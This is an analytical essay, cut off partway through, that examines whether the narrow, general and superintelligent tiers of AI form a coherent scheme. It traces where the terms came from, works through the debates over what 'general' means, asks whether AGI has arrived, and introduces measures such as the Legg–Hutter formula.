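# Is superintelligence a coherent category? The division of AI into narrow, general and superintelligent

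## What are the three tiers, and where did they come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that do things people use intelligence for, such as playing chess, translating a letter or planning a route. Writers often sort these systems into three tiers. Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks, however well. General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at about human level, or can learn to. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The tiers are usually presented as a single scale, with human ability at the middle tier.

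The usual example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also use it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, saying that such programs outplay people at chess but cannot apply that ability to any unrelated problem. General AI and superintelligence have no agreed examples. The main candidates for general AI, or AGI, are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are trained to predict the next word of a text and become able to answer questions, write and program. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that OpenAI said AGI might have arrived, or be close, with the release of its model Astra in September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came years earlier, with the first models to master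 language. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since long before it was fashionable, thinks today's machines still fall short of it.

### Where the names came from

The top tier is the oldest. Alan Turing warned in 1951, in a passage quoted by Wilks (2019), that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by Turing's colleague I. J. Good (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good used this definition to argue that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument uses only one of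 the activities that the definition covers, machine design. It also has no middle tier between the cleverest human and a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came three decades later, in a paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) to warn that new technologies could make military confrontations unstable. Gubrud used the phrase for systems, conscious or not, that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

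"Rival or surpass" sets a minimum but no maximum, and Gubrud doubted that machines would stay at the minimum for any time. A computer that could reason through a problem as a person does would also never tire, would have direct access to databases and fast arithmetic, and would produce copies of itself that didn't need twenty years of schooling. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," Gubrud wrote, and predicted that AI would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". The earliest known user of the term therefore saw little need for a separate human-level tier.

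Hardly anyone in AI noticed Gubrud's paper. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI and could not settle on a title. Goertzel told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the working title, "Real AI", was too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", unaware that Gubrud had used the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel recalls "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Goertzel was lukewarm about the phrase but liked its echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are meant to measure.

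In a passage that Burnell and colleagues quote, the book defines AGI as a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. The definition doesn't mention human beings. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted to distinguish their work from that of colleagues who built a new program for every job, and for that purpose it hardly mattered whether a system ended up slightly below human level or far above it. Goertzel describes the book's subject as broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond".

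The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known definition of "narrow AI" in 2005. In the passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he defines it as AI that performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence, and does so "at human levels or better". By this definition, a system with superhuman performance is still narrow if it performs only one function.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the word that most people now use for the top tier. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. Whether it runs on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious, made no difference. Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community: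 they can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and at many tasks they do much worse than one brain. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

Later writers repeat the definition from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a superintelligence is any intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". This is looser than the 1998 wording because it replaces "the best human brains" with "humans", without specifying which humans, and doesn't say whose interest counts. Later in the book, Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms, based on whether its advantage is in speed, in numbers or in quality of thought.

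### How they became a ladder

These authors were worried about different things (runaway machine design, war, the timidity of AI research), and none of them was trying to define one tier of three. Their definitions overlap: Good's ultraintelligent machine would count as an AGI by Gubrud's definition, and almost certainly by Goertzel and Pennachin's. By these older definitions, superintelligence is a kind of general AI. It becomes a separate tier only when someone defines general AI as limited to about the human level.

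Kurzweil and Bostrom did some of the work of joining the tiers into a sequence. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to grow steadily less narrow until it was as flexible as people are. In 2014, Bostrom described a machine that starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, later matches all of humanity combined, and ends as a "strong superintelligence" far beyond that. Popular writing added the matching abbreviations, ANI, AGI and ASI, and the habit of using them to explain what AI is. TechTalks' *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)*, a 2022 article for business readers that is hostile to the scheme, cites Tim Urban's "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence", a 2015 essay on the blog Wait But Why, as an example of it. The article also complains about sitting through too many corporate and government presentations that opened with the three categories. One reader commented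 that, after hundreds of AI research papers, they could not recall one that used all three terms. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but it fits a scheme that spread mainly outside the laboratories.

The three-tier division has since reached academic writing, at least in neighbouring fields. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper in ecological economics, introduces AI through "three levels of capability": ANI, AGI and ASI. It also places ASI later than AGI, as something that could emerge if an AGI began to improve itself.

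The three tiers are often confused with the distinction between "weak" and "strong" AI, which the philosopher John Searle drew in 1980. His distinction concerns minds, not breadth or skill. Weak AI is the view that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally has one. A machine that outdid every scientist and diplomat would give no support to strong AI in Searle's sense if it had no mind, and a program with a limited mind would confirm strong AI even if it weren't general. Kurzweil nevertheless used "strong AI" as the opposite of "narrow AI", which is one reason Goertzel wanted a new term. Another was that "weak" seemed an insulting word for Deep Blue. Zweibelson, writing for Marine Corps University, still treats superintelligence, AGI and strong AI as three names for one thing.

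### Two variables on one ladder

A more basic oddity in the ranking is that a pocket calculator belongs in the bottom tier, two below superintelligence, even though it is far better at arithmetic than any human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that narrow AI ranks below people, despite beating them at some tasks, because it can do only a few kinds of task and people can do a great many.

The three tiers combine two variables. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can handle. Level is how well it performs a given task, usually compared with people. Musser calls level "a second dimension, independent of generality", and describes the calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as general but "barely articulate". In 2010, Goertzel formally defined the generality of intelligence as distinct from its degree, and Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework also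 separates the two.

Two levels of breadth, narrow and broad, and three levels of ability, below human, about human and far above human, make a grid of six boxes. In the narrow row, a beginner's chess program is below human level, a program that plays like a decent club player is at about human level, and Deep Blue and the calculator are far above it. In the broad row, the first language models are below human level, an ordinary adult and AGI as most people now define it are at about human level, and superintelligence is far above it.

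The names of the tiers fit this grid badly. "Narrow AI" covers a whole row of three boxes, "AGI" and "superintelligence" cover one each, and the box for systems that are broad but weak has no name. The steps between tiers also change different things. Moving from narrow to general AI adds breadth. A calculator, which already does sums better than people, would have to get worse at them to make that move. Moving from general AI to superintelligence raises the level while breadth stays roughly the same.

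Much of the argument about chatbots has been over the unnamed category. O'Neill and colleagues define ANI as a system that performs "a single narrow function" at human level or better, and report that most experts put ChatGPT there, beside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. But ChatGPT has no obvious single narrow function. It works by predicting the next word, but people use it for essays, algebra and legal questions, and O'Neill and colleagues themselves describe it as excelling in some domains and doing poorly in others. The experts probably chose ANI because ChatGPT seemed too uneven for the middle tier, and there is only one tier below that.

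Breadth and level are not wholly independent, though Musser's phrase suggests they are. To count the kinds of task a system can handle, someone must first decide how well it has to do them. An early language model handles thousands of tasks if the standard is low, since it will attempt nearly any written task and make some progress, but very few if the standard is that of a competent professional. Two people who set different standards can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system is narrow or general.

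### Five complaints

People who call superintelligence incoherent may mean that its definition contradicts itself, that the definition leaves out something essential, that the category has a blurred boundary, that nothing will ever fit it, or that it serves no purpose. A careful reading of the definition can show whether it is contradictory or incomplete. Whether anything will ever fit the category depends on facts about machines, and whether it has a purpose depends on the arguments and rules in which people want to use it. A category with a contradictory definition is incoherent in the plainest sense, and one with an essential part missing is incoherent until somebody supplies that part. A blurred, empty or useless category can still be coherent, though there may be good reason to stop talking about it.

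Good's wording contains a small contradiction. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) ends in a draw whenever both players play correctly, and plenty of people do. No machine can far surpass them at it, so on a literal reading no machine could be ultraintelligent. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, removes the problem in his 2016 reference entry *Superintelligent* by grading performance in each domain as optimal, strongly superhuman, weakly superhuman, par-human or subhuman. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, so optimal play is enough at noughts and crosses. Bostrom's "virtually all" also avoids the problem, though less exactly, by allowing exceptions.

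Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence need not be all-knowing or all-powerful, neither of which physics permits. It might be unable to give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The requirement is only that no human could predict whether its estimate would be too high or too low, because it would already have taken into account anything a person could notice.

The objection that "human-level" is underspecified is harder to dismiss. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a series of online discussions of Bostrom's book, asked at which tasks an AI must be human-level, compared with which or how many humans, and at what cost. It is unclear whether AI would count as human-level if it replaced nearly every worker because it was cheap, while often doing the job less well. Most people once worked in farming and machines took over most of that work, so if the measure is workers replaced,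 machines like the combine harvester reached human level long ago. The same questions apply to "superhuman", which means some distance above a human level that nobody has defined precisely.

The definition of superintelligence doesn't specify how much each ability counts, which is a different problem from a blurred boundary. Suppose one system proves theorems better than any mathematician but misreads every social situation, and another has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. More testing can't settle which is closer to superintelligence, because the answer depends on how much mathematics should count against social skill. The boundary is blurred only in cases like a system that is slightly better than the best human experts at everything. People may hesitate over whether it "greatly" exceeds them, but they agree that a bigger lead would remove the doubt. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list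 "vague" among the faults of human-level intelligence as a standard, but they describe a missing specification under that heading. A system might score 3.56 under one model of general intelligence and get a very different result under an equally plausible model with different weights.

Nearly every useful category lacks a sharp boundary, so lacking one cannot by itself make a category incoherent. No particular day turns a child into an adult, and no particular grain of sand turns a pile into a heap. An ancient paradox concludes that adding grains one at a time should therefore never produce a heap, yet a lorry-load of sand is a heap and three grains are not. The lack of a sharp line between two things does not show that they are the same. A blurred category works as long as there are clear cases on either side and people agree on what moves a case from one side to the other. Where a law needs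 an exact line, legislators draw one, such as a voting age of eighteen, even though judgement develops gradually.

TechTalks' main complaint is that nothing will ever fit the category. The article argues that measuring today's software against AGI and ASI, which will never exist, makes no more sense than comparing horses to unicorns. That prediction may or may not be right, but it doesn't show that the category is incoherent, since the idea of a unicorn is clear enough for everyone to know that there are none. Failed forecasts don't show incoherence either. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. We can say he was wrong about the date only because his definition was clear enough to check.

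TechTalks also objects that the three categories don't correspond to any particular technology or area of research, and that talk of AGI and ASI distorts how people judge the software they have. This objection is about the categories' usefulness, and it has more force for a company choosing software than for someone asking, as Good did, what would follow if machines became better than people at designing machines. A category can also become less useful when people apply its name too broadly. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all United States documents would from then on refer to AI as "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, pointed out that the term already means intelligence that surpasses human capabilities, and that it was unclear whether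 Trump intended that meaning. If officials follow the instruction, federal documents will use the same name for a spam filter and a machine that outthinks every living scientist, and anyone writing a rule for only the second will need another term.

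## What does "general" mean in general AI?

The middle tier depends on the word "general", which people use in at least four ways. A system may be general because it already performs many kinds of task (performance), can learn many kinds of task (learning), covers the range of things people can do (human range), or can cope with any task that a computer could in principle carry out (universality). Many definitions combine these senses. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether the system must do the tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, and by whether it must cover all tasks, all important tasks, all human tasks, or only the important human tasks.

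### One system, four verdicts

Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counts as general AI depends on the definition. If "general" means performing many kinds of task, Astra is plainly general. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds test scores in mathematics, biology, hacking and reading string quartets from sheet music.

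The evidence on learning is good, but it comes from abstract games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the foundation warns that they lack the open-endedness of the real world. It is therefore unclear whether Astra could learn a job such as nursing quickly.

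Human range is harder to establish, because a single large gap in a system's abilities rules it out. OpenAI reports that Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, though this was the best score among the models it lists. The answer also depends on whether the range includes physical work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested sending a machine into a random kitchen to make a cup of coffee as a test, and none of Astra's launch tests resembles this.

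Universality is out of reach for Astra and for every other machine, since however much memory a machine has, some computable task needs more.

### LeCun against Hassabis

Two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about these meanings in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which he said "we suck" at because we can't hold enough branching lines of play in memory. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes an earlier talk in Paris in which he called "AGI" a misnomer and said that Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

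Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that any computer can. Hassabis argued that human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He answered the chess example by pointing out that people invented chess, as well as science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

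The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker part of this reply. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and with endless memory and time it could run any program, including any learning program. If that were enough to make a brain general, every laptop would be general too, and hardly any computer would be narrow.

The invention of chess is better evidence, because it concerns what people have managed with limited memory and short lives. Natural selection never favored anyone for designing an airliner, so the ability to do it must come from something broader than a set of inherited skills. LeCun answers that people invent the games and machines that human minds can cope with. A list of human achievements therefore leaves out anything nobody was able to think of.

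### The case against the word

LeCun developed the argument in February 2026 with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess. They answer that he is not good compared with the best computers, and that a program that easily beats him is not hard to write. We think of Carlsen as good because we compare him with other people, who are bad at chess.

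This is a fair point about level of performance, but it does little to show that people lack breadth. A person who plays chess worse than a machine can still play chess, cook and argue about politics. Being bad at chess would show that people are not general only if the standard for each task were the best performance that any machine can reach, and by that standard nothing is general, including the machines.

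Echolocation is a better example, since most people can't do it at all. But in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom uses bats, which outperform humans in a narrow domain, to show how a narrow capacity differs from general intelligence. An intelligence can have blind spots and still be much broader than a bat's.

They reply to Hassabis that people are neither universal nor general in his sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". We feel general, they argue, because we can't perceive our blind spots. They are right that people can handle only a sliver of all possible problems, but by that measure a person and a pocket calculator both cover practically nothing, and the word "general" was supposed to distinguish them.

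Goldfeder and colleagues then set three criteria for a useful definition of AGI. The definition must be feasible, meaning that such a system is possible in theory; internally consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general; and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They test well-known definitions from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, Hassabis, the AI researcher François Chollet, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and OpenAI's charter, and conclude that none meets all three criteria.

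| An AGI is a system that... | Whose definition | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| can do nearly any cognitive task people can | Hassabis | Not consistent | It covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
| acquires skills efficiently over a scope of tasks | Chollet | Not consistent | Chollet admits that human cognition is general only "in a limited sense" |
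| performs a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Morris and colleagues | Not feasible | Finite resources can't support it |
| achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Legg and Hutter | Not feasible | The environments are all the computable ones |
| outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Not consistent, not assessable | It covers only paid work, and the list of tasks keeps growing |

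OpenAI's definition appears twice in the original table, once credited to Morris and colleagues, and gets a different verdict each time.

Every "not consistent" verdict assumes that "general" means "without limits", but people seldom use the word that way. A general practitioner treats only humans, for example, and people don't consider the title contradictory. If OpenAI had called its goal "economically capable AI", the same system would pass the test. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the name of a whole field's goal matters, because people who believe that humans are general may aim only to imitate them. That is a good reason to choose a better name, but it doesn't make the definitions incoherent.

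The verdict on Morris and colleagues is harder to defend. Their definition requires human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, far fewer than all tasks, and people already achieve this with brains that run on about 20 watts. The objection to Legg and Hutter is much stronger because their formula covers every computable environment.

Assessability is the most useful of the three criteria. Goldfeder and colleagues think that definitions based on learning meet it automatically, because one can measure how fast a system learns new tasks. But somebody still has to choose the tasks. Their own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, covers tasks that have "utility", a term they acknowledge they haven't defined precisely.

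### What "no free lunch" proves

The verdict that unlimited generality isn't feasible rests on the No Free Lunch theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the 1997 version, in which David Wolpert and William Macready showed that any two methods of searching for a function's best value do equally well when averaged over all possible functions, provided neither method tries the same point twice. Wolpert had already proved a similar result about learning, which bears more directly on AI.

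Take a finite number of inputs, n, each with a correct answer of 0 or 1. A learner sees the correct answers for some of the inputs and guesses the others. There are 2ⁿ possible ways to assign answers to the inputs, and each assignment, f, is one possible world. Write E(L, f) for the share of unseen inputs that learner L gets wrong in world f. Then for every learner L, however clever or stupid,

(1/2ⁿ) × Σ E(L, f) = 1/2,

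where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ worlds. Averaged over every possible world, with each counting equally, no learner does better than a coin toss on what it hasn't seen.

Three days of weather are enough to check this. Each day is dry or wet, which makes eight possible worlds. Two forecasters see the first two days and predict the third. One always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and the other predicts the opposite.

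| Days 1, 2 and 3 | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| dry, dry, dry | right | wrong |
| dry, dry, wet | wrong | right |
| dry, wet, dry | wrong | right |
| dry, wet, wet | right | wrong |
| wet, dry, dry | right | wrong |
| wet, dry, wet | wrong | right |
| wet, wet, dry | wrong | right |
| wet, wet, wet | right | wrong |

Each forecaster is right in four of the eight worlds. A third forecaster with a more complicated rule would also be right in four, because each combination of weather on the first two days is followed by a dry third day in one world and a wet third day in another.

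The eight worlds aren't equally likely in real weather. Suppose the weather stays the same from one day to the next seven times in ten. The first forecaster is then right 70% of the time and the second 30%. The theorem still holds, but it no longer describes the situation, because it averages over all eight worlds equally, including those that rarely occur.

In larger problems, worlds where past cases don't help predict new ones vastly outnumber the rest. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 1,048,576 different patients, and so 2 to the power 1,048,576 ways to assign illness among them. There are fewer than 2 to the power 1,000,000 computer programs shorter than a million bits, about the length of a 20,000-word story, so these programs can produce less than one in 2 to the power 48,000 of those assignments. Nearly all the others are noise, and a doctor who knew about a million patients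 still couldn't use that knowledge to diagnose the next. Real doctors don't face this problem because diseases have causes.

The theorem proves that a learner has to favour some patterns over others to learn anything, and that no learner is best at every conceivable problem. That rules out one kind of universality, but it doesn't show that a single system can't be good at law, medicine and plumbing, since all three belong to the same structured world. Hassabis and LeCun both accept the theorem, so it can't settle their disagreement.

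Goldfeder and colleagues also conclude from this that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They argue that a specialist that puts all its resources into one task should usually beat a generalist that spreads them out, and cite AlphaFold, which predicted protein structures far better than any earlier program. But this is a claim about engineering, and the evidence for it is mixed. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and hurt when they compete for capacity. They also accept that a generalist could match the specialist if it sent each task to a specialised part of itself. From the outside, that generalist would still be a single system that folds both proteins and laundry.

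### Skill and the speed of learning it

Chollet's 2019 definition separates skill from intelligence, which most tests of AI conflate. Skill is how well a system does a task. Intelligence, as Goldfeder and colleagues quote the definition, is "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, accounting for priors, experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, experience is the practice it gets, and generalising is harder when new tasks are less like the old ones.

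Skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because a developer can raise it by adding more training or built-in knowledge. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, and would adapt faster if the rules changed. The definition also explains why we say a newborn baby has some sort of general intelligence, although the baby can do almost nothing.

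ARC-AGI-3 tests a version of this idea. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which combines the ability to learn with the range of human skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the games avoid language and outside knowledge so that systems gain no advantage from the text they were trained on. The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the human standard. It expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games, but Astra used about half as many actions per level as the median person who completed that level.

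The software that connected Astra to the games helped it reach that result by preserving its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensing long sessions. Astra scored up to 99.9% with this software, but 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, and says it announced at the test's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is one.

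Efficiency also depends on how it is measured. Astra needs fewer actions than most people but far more energy. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while Astra's best run through the test cost nearly $19,000. Counting actions also leaves out the training that came before the model's first move. Chollet's definition includes prior knowledge and earlier practice, but there is no agreed way to compare a person's childhood with a model's training on much of the Internet.

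### Which tasks count?

All of these meanings except universality need a list of tasks, and some idea of how much each task matters. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this a formal requirement. A claim that system A is an AGI has to specify four things: a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that gives each task its weight, a way of scoring performance Π, and a budget B of time, memory and other resources. A's generality is then its average score over tasks drawn from μ:

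G(A) = average of Π(task, A; B), with tasks drawn according to μ.

Without μ, Majumdar argues, "A is AGI" is neither true nor false, because it doesn't yet state anything definite.

Suppose a system scores 0.9 on office work and 0.3 on repairing machinery, and the pass mark is an average of 0.7. The same system passes with 0.84 if nine tasks in ten are office work, but fails with 0.36 if nine in ten are repairs. Majumdar's simpler proof takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, and puts all the weight on each in turn.

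The proof is correct, but its result is no more surprising than the fact that a student's average mark depends on which exams count. People who ask whether a machine is general don't have in mind a distribution with only one task. Majumdar allows for this by accepting claims about a stated class of distributions, such as every reasonable mix of the jobs that people now do. It makes sense to call a system general if it passes on all of those.

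Majumdar's claim that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy generality is too strong. His theorem covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows an AGI to fail on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 2%, a shift in the mix of less than three percentage points cannot disqualify it. An arbitrarily small change can disqualify only a system that is already at the 5% limit.

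What survives is the requirement to specify the tasks, and it applies equally to the "domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

### Has general AI arrived?

People who agree on most of the facts disagree about whether AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in a 2023 essay that it did. According to Musser, their reason was that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word is a single task, but doing it well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it makes everything else possible. This isn't true of people, since some patients who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. He is using "general" in the performance sense, with a low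 standard for each task, and by that definition he is right.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego set a higher standard in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. They require breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. According to Johnson, writing for the university, they don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mind, or superhuman abilities. The four sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest includes adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, and the highest includes revolutionary scientific discovery. They concluded that language models had reached the first two levels and that few people ever reach the third.

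The main argument quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* is that it's unfair to require much stronger evidence of general intelligence from machines than from individual people. We do require less from people, but we have a reason. When someone wins a medal in mathematics, we can assume that they can also count the chairs in a room, because nearly everyone can. With a machine we have to check. Using the same standard of evidence for both would be fair only if the same abilities occurred together in machines as in people.

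In September 2026, OpenAI's position on whether AGI had arrived was less definite than the headlines. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but Axios reports that he described AGI's arrival as his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Fortune (2026), he said that AGI had come in pieces rather than in the single moment he once expected. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

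OpenAI could have used its own definition. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, sets Brockman's remark beside the company's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Excellent results in mathematics and puzzle games don't establish that a system meets the charter's standard, and OpenAI doesn't claim they do in its written announcement of Astra.

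The doubters don't all apply the same test either. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is a strange objection to calling a system human-level, since one that did everything Goertzel can do would easily qualify. The second is about the range of human abilities. If people can be creative and Astra can't, it lacks part of that range. Hassabis seems to have the whole range in mind too. In January 2026 he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. Later that year, according to The Decoder, he thought it possible within five years.

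Bach's objection, as he told Musser, is that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to learn from the whole Internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. Chen and colleagues would reply that speed and efficiency may result from general intelligence but are not part of what it is. Anyone who accepts Chollet's definition has to agree with Bach.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, was impressed by Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 but denied that they proved AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) predicted that the model would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. When Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days later, Marcus objected that Huang had given no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with that criticism but applies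 it to Marcus too, because several of the ten requirements for AGI that he has named in a bet look more like requirements for superintelligence.

Agüera y Arcas has noticed the same drift and told Musser that many people who talk about AGI now mean ASI. Bach may be one of them. The system he describes would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. If that is the standard for general AI, very little separates it from superintelligence.

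## Can intelligence be placed on a single scale?

Ranking AI systems from narrow to superintelligent requires a way to tell which of two systems is more intelligent. This is easy when one of them does everything better. When each is better at something, the ranking depends on how much each ability counts. A single scale settles every such case by giving each system one number for overall intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that forecasts of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on such a scale. A graph can show intelligence growing exponentially only if its vertical axis measures some quantity of intelligence.

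The most ambitious proposal for such a scale comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Psychologists who design IQ tests choose the questions and how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter wanted to derive those weights from the theory of computation instead, so that no culture or species would have a built-in advantage.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

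Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

The letter π stands for the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person, and is formally a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, receives each action and sends back an observation and a reward. Chess, with a reward for winning, is one environment, and a game of guessing coin tosses is another. E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment,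 so it lies between 0 and 1. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

The remaining symbol, K(μ), is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so a complexity of ten bits gives a weight of 1/1,024, and twenty bits gives about a millionth.

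Legg and Hutter give two reasons for weighting environments this way. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and intelligent people prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth is 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. The weights reward agents that choose the simpler pattern. They also mean that the No Free Lunch theorem, which counts every possible world equally, doesn't apply here.

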